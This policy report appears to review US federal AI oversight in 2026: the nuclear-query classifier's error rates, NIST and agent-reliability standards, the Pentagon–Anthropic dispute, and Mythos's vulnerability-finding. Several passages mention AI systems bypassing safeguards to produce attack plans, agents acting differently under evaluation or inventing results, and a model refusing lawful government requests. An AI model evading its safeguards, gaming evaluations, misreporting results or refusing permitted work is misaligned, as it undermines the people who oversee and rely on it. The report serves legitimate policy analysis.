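With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, reviewers would have to read more than a hundred flagged conversations to find a dangerous one, while at 0.001%, about half of the flagged conversations would be dangerous. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time.

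A test with 80 harmless prompts cannot distinguish a false-alarm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.001%. A classifier with the higher rate would flag none of the 80 about 92% of the time, and one with the lower rate about 99.9% of the time. Even a classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts would have a 5% chance of flagging none. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, Anthropic would need about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms. For 0.001%, it would need about 300,000, far too many for NNSA experts to check by hand.

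Anthropic probably has a good estimate of the classifier's false-alarm rate. Nearly all of Claude's traffic is harmless, so the share of conversations that the classifier flags sets a rough ceiling on that rate. If it flagged one conversation in 50,000, for example, the false-alarm rate couldn't be much above 0.002%. Anthropic could publish the flagged share without revealing anything about weapons or users, but its announcement says only that the classifier performed well.

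The lower rate is more plausible than it looks, because most conversations have nothing to do with nuclear physics and a decent classifier should almost never flag them. If one conversation in 1,000 touched on nuclear subjects, and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of those and nothing else, its false-alarm rate across all conversations would be 0.001%.

A second check also makes a high false-alarm rate easier to tolerate. If it cleared 99% of the 10,000 false alarms in the example and kept all the true ones, reviewers would again have only about 100 false alarms to read. Anthropic's newer classifiers against jailbreaks work this way. A classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one that needs more, so the first can raise more false alarms without causing needless refusals.

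### Did Claude need it?

According to TechRadar's *Anthropic will nuke your attempt to use AI to build a nuke*, Anthropic considers the risk of a chatbot helping someone build a nuclear bomb more than hypothetical, because powerful models may have access to sensitive technical documents and could pass on what they contain. A model might also piece together something secret from facts that are individually public. The article grants that the classifier might seem over the top, and there are good reasons to doubt that a chatbot could help anyone build a bomb. It can't supply enriched uranium or plutonium, which are usually the hardest things to obtain, and a government that has them probably also has physicists. Secret weapon designs also should not be in a model's training data.

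The results of the NNSA's year of testing are the best evidence on this question, but outsiders can't see them. The agency helped build a safeguard, which suggests that it saw a risk worth guarding against. But its job includes preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, so it might well have wanted a safeguard even if its testers had learned nothing useful from Claude.

The case is stronger for radiological weapons such as dirty bombs, which use ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material and don't require a nuclear chain reaction. The NNSA's Wendin Smith told Axios in 2024 that testing should cover radiological as well as nuclear risks, but the published detection rate covers only queries about nuclear weapons.

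Claude's other safeguards are also weak enough that an extra one still has some value. In November, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported that federal investigators had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to develop detailed plans for attacks despite the models' safeguards.

### The risk of sharing weapons knowledge

Safety work of this kind could also spread dangerous knowledge. In March 2026 Anthropic advertised for an expert on chemical weapons and explosives who also knew about dirty bombs. Mediafax's *Anthropic caută un expert în arme pentru a opri „utilizarea abuzivă catastrofală”*, a Romanian article based on BBC reporting, says some experts warned that such work gives AI tools information about weapons, even if their makers instruct them not to use it. Anthropic answered that the job was similar to posts it had already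 created in other sensitive fields, which doesn't really address the objection.

The NNSA gave Anthropic indicators but withheld the secrets themselves, and the nuclear classifier is a separate program from Claude, so Anthropic could build it without teaching Claude anything new about weapons. Anyone who stole the indicators would still learn which questions to avoid, and perhaps which subjects the NNSA considers most important. That risk would grow with every company that received a copy.

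Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*, that Anthropic was recruiting analysts for nuclear, chemical and biological harm. These analysts could help the company write better tests and judge flagged conversations, but it would still need the NNSA for anything classified.

### Whether other developers adopted it

Anthropic offered its approach as a blueprint for any developer willing to work with the NNSA. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the company planned to share the details through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that also includes Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

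No other developer appears to have announced that it uses the classifier or has built its own version with the NNSA. The Frontier Model Forum has a group working on nuclear risks, which aims to agree on the main threats and on ways to test for and reduce them, but the forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* names no company that has adopted the classifier. The forum releases material on this subject only after careful expert review, so a company could have adopted the classifier without announcing it.

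"Easily" may also be optimistic. Another company would need the indicators and the NNSA's permission to use them, and would have to tune a classifier to its own traffic and find people to review what it flags. The approach also does little for open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, since their users can leave the classifier out. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI's general testing had reached five developers by May 2026, but Anthropic's is the only publicly known classifier built with the NNSA.

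During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over terms of use, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. An NNSA spokesperson then said that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of its technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). It is unclear what this meant for the joint work on the classifier. Anthropic could presumably keep running the classifier by itself, but without the NNSA it would have no one to update the indicators or check the classifier against classified knowledge as Anthropic's models improve.

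A more permanent arrangement might have withstood the dispute better. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) recommends regular channels between AI developers, government, the national laboratories and military operators, including a way to report incidents. It summarises a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists, where many of the concerns raised were about AI in nuclear command systems. Participants said that policymakers often don't understand current models well enough to write precise rules, and developers often don't understand how nuclear forces operate.

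### Other work by Energy's laboratories

OpenAI also works with the laboratories on nuclear security, but it gives them models and safety advice rather than building a safeguard for the public version of ChatGPT. In January 2025 it agreed to make its models available to about 15,000 scientists and to install one on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for researchers there and at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. The planned work included reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials. OpenAI researchers with security clearances would review some of the uses and advise on AI safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*.

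The laboratories do not seem to have built a similar classifier with any developer for biological or chemical weapons. The closest project in biology is a Los Alamos study of how scientists could safely use models such as GPT-4o in their research. The closest in chemistry is DualChem, which came from CAISI's partnership with Scale AI and measures models' behaviour without blocking anything.

Anthropic says the partnership could serve as an example for other areas of national security. Developers may have less need for a federal partner in biology and chemistry, because scientists publish much of the relevant knowledge and companies can hire people who have it. But published knowledge is also easier for an AI model to learn, so safeguards matter at least as much in these fields as they do for nuclear weapons.

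## Federal work on everyday reliability: NIST tests, agent standards and GSA purchasing

Most federal testing of frontier models, including CAISI's pre-release testing, examines what an attacker could do with them. An office that uses a model to process benefit claims has the more ordinary worry that the model will get the claims wrong. Several agencies began working on this problem in 2026. Most of that work is at an early stage, and there is no clear sign yet that it has changed any developer's model.

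### Why a high average can mislead

The problem is most serious for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as email or a database. If an agent gets each step of a 20-step task right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent and never corrected, it completes about 82% of such tasks correctly (0.99²⁰). At that rate, it would mishandle about 180 of every 1,000 claims an office gave it. To complete 99% of the tasks correctly, it would have to get about 99.95% of steps right, which means one-twentieth as many errors.

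The result depends heavily on the two assumptions. An agent that caught and fixed half of its own errors would finish about 90% of the tasks. How errors are spread across tasks also matters. With the same average of 99% per step, an agent could finish as few as 80% of tasks if every failed task contained a single wrong step, or as many as 99% if it got every step wrong in one task out of a hundred and made no errors in the rest. So a developer who reports only the accuracy per step tells the buyer fairly little about how many tasks the agent will finish.

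Even the share of tasks an agent finishes doesn't measure whether it fails on the same ones each time. If it always fails on the same 18% of tasks, the office can give those tasks to a person, but if the failures are random, someone has to check everything. Telling these cases apart requires running the same tasks repeatedly, as Li and colleagues did.

### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

On 27 July 2026 NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that grades models on questions their developers have not seen. Kelley described it as a platform for safety analysis, but its first three tests measure skill at specialised work with images. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes them:

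- **Quantum dots (641 images).** These tiny structures trap single electrons and could become parts of quantum computers. The model looks at part of a chart of a device's electrical response and estimates the probability that it shows no dot, one dot or two.
- **Genetics (10,000 images).** The model looks at DNA sequencing data and decides whether a list of variants, places where the DNA differs from a reference genome, is entirely correct.
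- **Public safety (3,000 trials).** The model looks at three frames from a video and decides whether they contain evidence of a public-safety event.

NIST withholds the questions, as Scale AI did with DualChem's, so that no model can learn the answers in advance. This also lets NIST use data that their owners would never publish. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), the agency plans to eventually offer hundreds of tests, with enough security for government data that are sensitive but not classified. A developer could not easily build such a test itself because it has no access to an agency's files.

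Anyone who accepts the rules can take part by submitting a model or by supplying data and a task. A hospital, for example, could supply its own images and learn how the leading models handle them. NIST publishes the scores with margins of error and names the organisation that submitted each model. This openness helps buyers, but it gives companies that expect a poor score a reason not to take part.

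By mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* covered only "Example Model 1", an unnamed open-source model from autumn 2025. The model did badly on at least two of the three tests. The score on the genetics test is the average of two error rates, the share of faulty lists that a model accepts and the share of correct lists that it rejects. The example model scored 0.56, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

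NIST's *Quantum Dot Control* (2026) scores the quantum test by the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, so lower is better. A model that always gave the three possibilities equal odds would score at most 0.22. The example model scored 0.27, with a margin of error from 0.24 to 0.30. Overconfidence could produce such a score. For example, on clear-cut images, a model that was certain every time but right only 60% of the time would score about 0.27. The test therefore penalises a model whose confidence doesn't reflect how likely it is to be wrong, and Rabanser and colleagues count accurate confidence as part of reliability.

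The example model scored 0.07 on the public-safety test. NIST weights the two kinds of error differently in that test, so the score isn't a plain error rate.

A buyer can learn almost nothing about current frontier models from these results. In its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, NIST warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. None of the three tests involves a long task, and the specifications for the quantum and genetics tests do not call for repeated runs. The first version of AITE could not detect the problem in the 20-step example.

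NIST's August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), comes closer to what a buyer of agents needs. It sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own tests of AI systems, including agents. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) NIST took comments until 6 October. An organisation that follows the method should learn how a system performs in its own work, but its results will be hard to compare with those of other organisations.

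### Standards and guidance for agents

CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST argues in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* that people may be slow to adopt agents if they lack confidence in their reliability. The initiative supports standards written by industry, open protocols that let agents work with other software, and research into agents' security and identity. An agent with its own identity can log in under its own name, so a company can limit what it may do and later trace a mistake to it. These controls would help contain failures, but no part of the initiative is designed to measure how often agents complete their tasks.

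The initiative's early output was mostly questions. CAISI had already asked in January for advice on measuring and improving the security of agents, according to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026). Another part of NIST published a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and get permission to act, with comments due by 2 April. CAISI also planned meetings from April about what keeps particular industries from adopting AI. NIST promised guidelines and research, but it is unclear whether the initiative has produced a finished standard. Waiting has some merit, since a standard written too early could lock in a poor design.

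The security agencies moved faster. On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, guidance it wrote with the NSA and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA tells organisations not to give agents broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to monitor them continuously. In the full text, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive material.

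Several of the failures described in this security guidance can happen without an attacker. An agent with the goal of keeping a system running might switch off security updates because they require a restart. In a group of agents, one may invent a result that the others accept as true. The agencies also warn that an error can spread from one step to the next. This would make failures more harmful without changing the 82% in the 20-step example, where a task already fails at the first error. An agent that misreads a claimant's income at step 3 may have rejected the claim, sent the letter and closed the file by step 20.

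For this reason the agencies want a person to approve any action where a mistake could have serious consequences, such as deleting critical records, Cybersecurity Dive reports. In the benefits office, an official who checked each claim before the letter went out could catch many wrong decisions, so that those claims were only delayed. The check would take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save, but the agencies accept this and advise organisations to put reversibility ahead of efficiency until tests and standards mature.

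The guidance contains no pass mark, so a buyer can't use it to accept or reject a product. The agencies also note that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so a test score may be too optimistic. According to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*, the agencies ask researchers to develop robust tests specifically for agents, which suggests they don't consider the existing ones adequate.

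### The four words in Presidential Memorandum 11

In June 2026 President Trump told the military and intelligence agencies to give their staff broad access to the most advanced models "without delay". That instruction is in some tension with the NSA's advice from a few weeks earlier. An agency could follow both by letting analysts draft and summarise with a model while keeping AI agents away from sensitive work, but an official under pressure to adopt AI quickly may not make that distinction.

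The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also requires the AI that these agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines each term but sets no test or pass mark for any of them.

| Word | Definition in the memorandum | Nearest public test |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | Repeated office tasks, as in Li and colleagues; AITE measures accuracy on three narrow tasks |
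| Robust | Maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones | Private tests that add hazards to a task; CAISI's attacks on safeguards |
| Steerable | People can shape its internal behaviour towards given objectives | No obvious federal test |
| Controllable | People can monitor it and correct it | No obvious federal test; the May guidance recommends monitoring and human approval |

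The definition of reliability closely follows NIST's, but it leaves out how long a system must work. This matters for agents, since one that works well for ten minutes may still fail during a task that takes hours. Steerability looks hardest to test, because its definition refers to a system's internal behaviour and most tests measure only what the system does.

Trump gave the secretary of war, acting through the NSA's director, and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard testing methods, which made them due by late October. It is unclear whether the officials delivered them, and parts may remain classified. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* calls the memorandum's standard precise and says it makes assurance a term of the contract. The definitions are reasonably clear, but a contractor could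 not tell from them whether an agent that finishes 82% of its tasks would pass.

The memorandum does require agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. This penalty seems better suited to disputes over contract terms, like the Pentagon's with Anthropic, than to a model's error rate.

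Another provision, which could affect reliability more directly, requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That would stop an update from breaking something an agency had already tested, but it could also delay an urgent repair, such as OpenAI's one-day fix to ChatGPT Agent.

### How purchasing could reach the product

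Civilian agencies can influence developers more gently, through what they choose to buy. On 18 March 2026, CAISI and GSA announced a partnership to evaluate AI on USAi, GSA's platform for trying out AI tools. According to GSA, CAISI will help it choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal work, and the two will write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) adds that they will create tools to measure a system's performance after an agency starts using it. Neither agency announced a minimum score or any requirement for developers.

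If tests on USAi showed that a model often submitted forms without the necessary attachments, an agency could require a low rate of such errors in its next contract. A developer that wanted the contract would have to retrain the model or add a check to the software around it. If the developer sold the same product to everyone, its other customers would benefit too.

For the agent in the 20-step example, an average score would be a poor condition. A buyer should ask for:

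- the share of whole tasks that the agent finishes correctly, using tasks from the agency's own work
- the results of repeated runs on each task, so that the buyer can see whether the same tasks keep failing
- the number of runs, since it takes about 300 without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%
- separate rates for each kind of error, because wrongly paying a claim and wrongly refusing one have different costs
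- evidence of what the agent does after a mistake, including whether it notices, stops and can undo the damage
- new results whenever the developer changes the model.

The separate rates matter in AITE's genetics test because a model could score 0.25 either by making each kind of error 25% of the time or by accepting half of the faulty lists and never rejecting a correct one. A laboratory that relied on the model to catch faulty lists would much prefer the first model.

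GSA's federal contracts cover more than $116 billion in products and services, but AI makes up only part of that. A developer with large commercial sales may decline to retrain a model for one customer, or may build a separate government version that leaves the public product unchanged. Purchasing should work best where other customers want the same improvement.

GSA may also be considering stricter terms. Tech Jacks Solutions' *US Federal AI Procurement Tightens* reports a draft GSA contract clause with a 72-hour reporting requirement. This is weak evidence because the article marks its source as awaiting confirmation.

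### Does the market already supply this?

The case for leaving everyday reliability to the market is fairly strong. Customers notice when a model mishandles a refund and can switch to a competitor, so developers have a commercial reason to fix ordinary errors. Private researchers also test a far wider range of work than NIST does, including the hundreds of office tasks that Li and colleagues used.

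Researchers from Nvidia and several academic institutions had already published a quantum benchmark three months before AITE's launch. *QCalEval* (2026) tests how well models read the charts that scientists use to calibrate quantum computers. It has 243 samples from 22 families of experiments, and the best general-purpose model scored 72.3 on average without worked examples. NIST's quantum task is different, but similar enough to raise the question of why a federal agency should pay for another test.

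NIST has no commercial interest in AI, unlike Nvidia and many other benchmark producers. It can also keep its test questions secret for years and use sensitive government data that a private tester would struggle to get.

Customers also notice some failures much more easily than others. A business will hear about a missing refund from the person who didn't receive it, but an agency may never find out that an AI agent wrongly rejected one claim in fifty, particularly if the claimants don't appeal. Those claimants also can't go to another agency. The government has to check this work whatever the market does, because it buys the agents and is responsible for their decisions.

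The case for federal involvement is therefore strongest for the government's own purchases and for tests that need data nobody else can use. It is weaker for general tests of office work or programming, where NIST would mostly repeat what others do faster. AITE could eventually provide evidence on this if the large developers submit their models. If the rankings match those on public tests, NIST's secret questions are probably adding little, but if models that lead the public tests do much worse on NIST's, buyers will have a good reason to want a federal tester.

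## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over terms of use

A government customer can also use its purchasing power to press a developer to drop limits on its model. In early 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to permit every lawful use of Claude. Anthropic kept two limits, partly because it thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for the uses they prohibited. The government then labelled the company a risk to national security, and courts have disagreed about whether that was legal.

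### The contract and the two limits

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

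Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits. It cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude, or change or switch off a model the Pentagon has installed. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The Pentagon did not at first treat the limits as a danger. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

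In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include similar wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to give up two of them.

### The ultimatum and the designation

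On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national-security systems, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. The second threat treated Anthropic as essential, which contradicted the first.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later his under secretary, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

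The Pentagon's chief information officer set a 180-day deadline, which would have expired around 1 September. The work apparently took longer, since Vincent was still reporting on the move on 11 September in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). In the meantime, the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). When CNBC asked Michael in November whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he ruled out "war activities" but not necessarily other uses.

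### Two lawsuits

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

The California case concerns a law about adversaries who might sabotage or subvert military systems. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied the law to a company that wasn't an adversary. The Pentagon conceded making procedural errors. Lin concluded that she should cancel the designation, but she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

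The other case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. It concerns the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that the act covers "any person" who might disrupt or manipulate a system. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the case depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon needed.

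The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after installation. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

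Both rulings can stand because the laws define the risk differently, but the courts disagree about motive. Lin found retaliation for Anthropic's speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing its terms.

In early December 2026 the Washington designation was still in force. On 13 October, Anthropic had asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Clearinghouse case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court does not appear to have ruled on it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though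 three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

Lin's August ruling was still in effect in late September, and it is unclear whether the government has appealed it. The government's earlier appeal of her temporary order was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' Pentagon work, but other agencies can still buy Claude.

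### Who sets the limits on military use?

The Pentagon's main argument is that a supplier that forbids lawful uses of its product gets a say in military decisions without answering to voters. Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and elected leaders and their appointees decide what it should do within the law. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department did not want to carry out mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or develop weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). In the Pentagon's view, the limits were therefore unnecessary, and accepting them would only have established that a company could impose them.

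The Pentagon also makes the practical argument that a commander needs to know a tool will work. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company for an exception to a limit. That would work poorly during a missile attack. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) likewise says that a vendor that controls lawful uses creates operational uncertainty.

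Anthropic replies that it never objected to a particular operation or sought to approve operations individually. It says Claude cannot yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. It argues that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. It also claims a seller's ordinary right to set terms. The Pentagon could refuse those terms and buy elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers.

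The Pentagon's argument is a strong reason not to buy Claude, and even Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own vendor. It is a much weaker reason to stop an office-supplies company from using Claude because it sells to the Army, which is roughly what Hegseth announced in February. Anthropic has a weaker case when it objects that the law has fallen behind, because Congress is responsible for updating the law.

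The two sides also describe the limits differently. Michael told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, which would make Claude useless to many defence contractors. Lin's order describes only two remaining limits in the terms that apply to the Pentagon itself. Contractors who use the stricter commercial version may face more limits, which could explain part of the difference.

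### Who should judge whether a model is ready?

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as reliable. If Anthropic trains Claude to refuse a request and it refuses, the model is working as intended, but an officer who gave a lawful order will see a failure. According to PJ Media, the appeal record includes refusals of some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Anthropic later resolved such problems, as it did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff using the commercial version in 2025 found that it refused some of their prompts. These fixes are the clearest improvement in this case, and they came from ordinary customer feedback rather than from the ultimatum.

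Anthropic has seen more of Claude's failures than anyone else. In January Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". But Anthropic knows less than the Pentagon about the weapon, the battlefield and what a human crew would do instead, and it cannot observe how the model performs in military use.

The Pentagon already evaluates Claude for everyday work. Before approving each new version, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare the results with human answers. Anthropic does not supervise these tests. The obvious worry is that the Pentagon wants the tool quickly. In the section on responsible AI in his January memorandum, Hegseth promised to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism".

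The government argued in court that AI models are so opaque that Anthropic could hide a harmful change in a new version. This is another reason for caution, because tests that would miss a deliberate flaw could easily miss an accidental one. At the May hearing, Katsas called the model unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If they are right, the model's unpredictability and opacity are also good reasons not to let Claude choose targets.

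An independent tester would have less reason to favour either answer, but no public body appears to have this job. CAISI's published work concerns dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and Presidential Memorandum 11 leaves the testing methods for national-security AI to the officials whose agencies will use it.

A useful test would cover one decision, such as whether a vehicle in drone footage is a lawful target. The tester would write scenarios that the developer had never seen, including decoys, jammed signals and nearby civilians, and give the same scenarios to trained crews. Everyone would agree beforehand on the highest acceptable rate for each kind of error. To show with 95% confidence that the model picks a wrong target in fewer than 1 in 10,000 decisions, the tester would need about 30,000 independent scenarios without a mistake. If the model made one mistake, the tester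 would need about 47,000 scenarios in total.

Showing that a model isn't ready could take far fewer test scenarios than showing that it is. If a model chose the wrong target in 10 of 300 scenarios, its true error rate would almost certainly be above 1%. So if Anthropic is right that Claude isn't ready, a modest test could confirm it. Showing that Claude is ready would require a huge test, and the result would apply only to conditions like those tested. An enemy would look for conditions the tester had left out. Neither side appears to have published error rates for either disputed use.

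The surveillance limit is harder to settle by testing. Tests could measure how often a model wrongly flags people. At a rate of 0.1%, a model screening 340 million Americans would wrongly flag 340,000 of them. But Anthropic also objects to what accurate surveillance could do, and a more reliable model would make that problem worse.

The most sensible arrangement would have an independent tester measure the model's error rate for a given use and accountable officials decide what rate is acceptable. A developer could still decline to sell its model for that use, and the Pentagon could buy from someone else.

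### Which work stopped and which continued

Many agencies acted within days of Trump's order. GSA removed Anthropic's models from its USAi platform, and the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs also cut off access to Claude. The NNSA, Anthropic's partner on the nuclear classifier, issued stop-work orders. On 18 March, GSA and CAISI announced their plan to evaluate models on USAi, which presumably still lacked Anthropic's models.

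The March injunction let civilian agencies return to Anthropic, and MeriTalk reported in April that the company could continue working with them. The injunction did not require agencies to return, and it is unclear how many did. One of Anthropic's business partners had already switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract.

Other cooperation continued. CAISI kept its testing agreement with Anthropic even though other parts of the Commerce Department had removed the company's products. Anthropic briefed officials on its new Mythos model before outsiders received it, and by April the NSA, part of the Pentagon, and NASA were reportedly using it. NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services weeks earlier. Lin thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. That seems right, although an agency could reasonably trust a supplier to find software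 flaws and still not want to depend on it in combat.

Among other developers, OpenAI's terms are the best documented. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits look at least as strict as Anthropic's, yet the Pentagon does not appear to have designated OpenAI a risk. OpenAI may have left the final decision about a disputed use to the Pentagon, or Anthropic's public defiance may have mattered more than its terms. Amodei privately called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge. It is unclear whether Google, Microsoft or xAI changed their terms.

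### Does the designation discourage honesty about weaknesses?

The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company said its product was not good enough for certain jobs. Other developers could conclude that they should not disclose doubts about their own products. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures could chill professional debate. In October, 17 former officials warned that the D.C. Circuit's ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). These predictions come from supporters of Anthropic's side, and most concern retaliation in general rather than retaliation for reporting faults.

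There is more direct evidence that candour can hurt a developer in court, which a cautious company lawyer would notice. The D.C. Circuit majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. In November the America First Policy Institute cited the company's warnings about frontier AI when it urged the court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

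However, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed two months after the designation to let CAISI test their models, and Anthropic kept sharing information about Mythos. Amodei had also explained Claude's limitations to the Pentagon privately for weeks without being punished. Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute became public. Neither court found that the government had punished a company for privately reporting a fault.

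The financial damage was also smaller than Anthropic had feared. It warned that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, but it went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. The valuation is weak evidence of how frightening the threat was in March, because Lin's injunction blocked the widest measures within weeks.

The evidence suggests that developers have become warier of publicly calling a model unfit for military use, or at least have good reason to be. It doesn't show that they are hiding faults from federal testers, though hidden faults would be hard to detect. CAISI could investigate by comparing the lists of known weaknesses that developers gave it before and after March 2026. Even a clear drop in the number reported would be difficult to attribute to the designation, since the government also removed a CAISI director with ties to Anthropic in April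 and issued an export-control order against the company in June.

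## Claude Mythos Preview and Executive Order 14409

In April 2026, about a month after the Pentagon blacklisted the company, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too dangerous to release to the public. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. It identified thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, so no fix exists when an attacker first uses it. Human researchers had reportedly missed some of the flaws for decades, according to Mondaq's legal analysis *License To Model* (2026).

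The model was working as intended when it found these flaws. The danger was that anyone using it could apply the same skill to break into a browser rather than repair one. Its reliability therefore depended on whether the rules on access and the safeguards on requests would hold.

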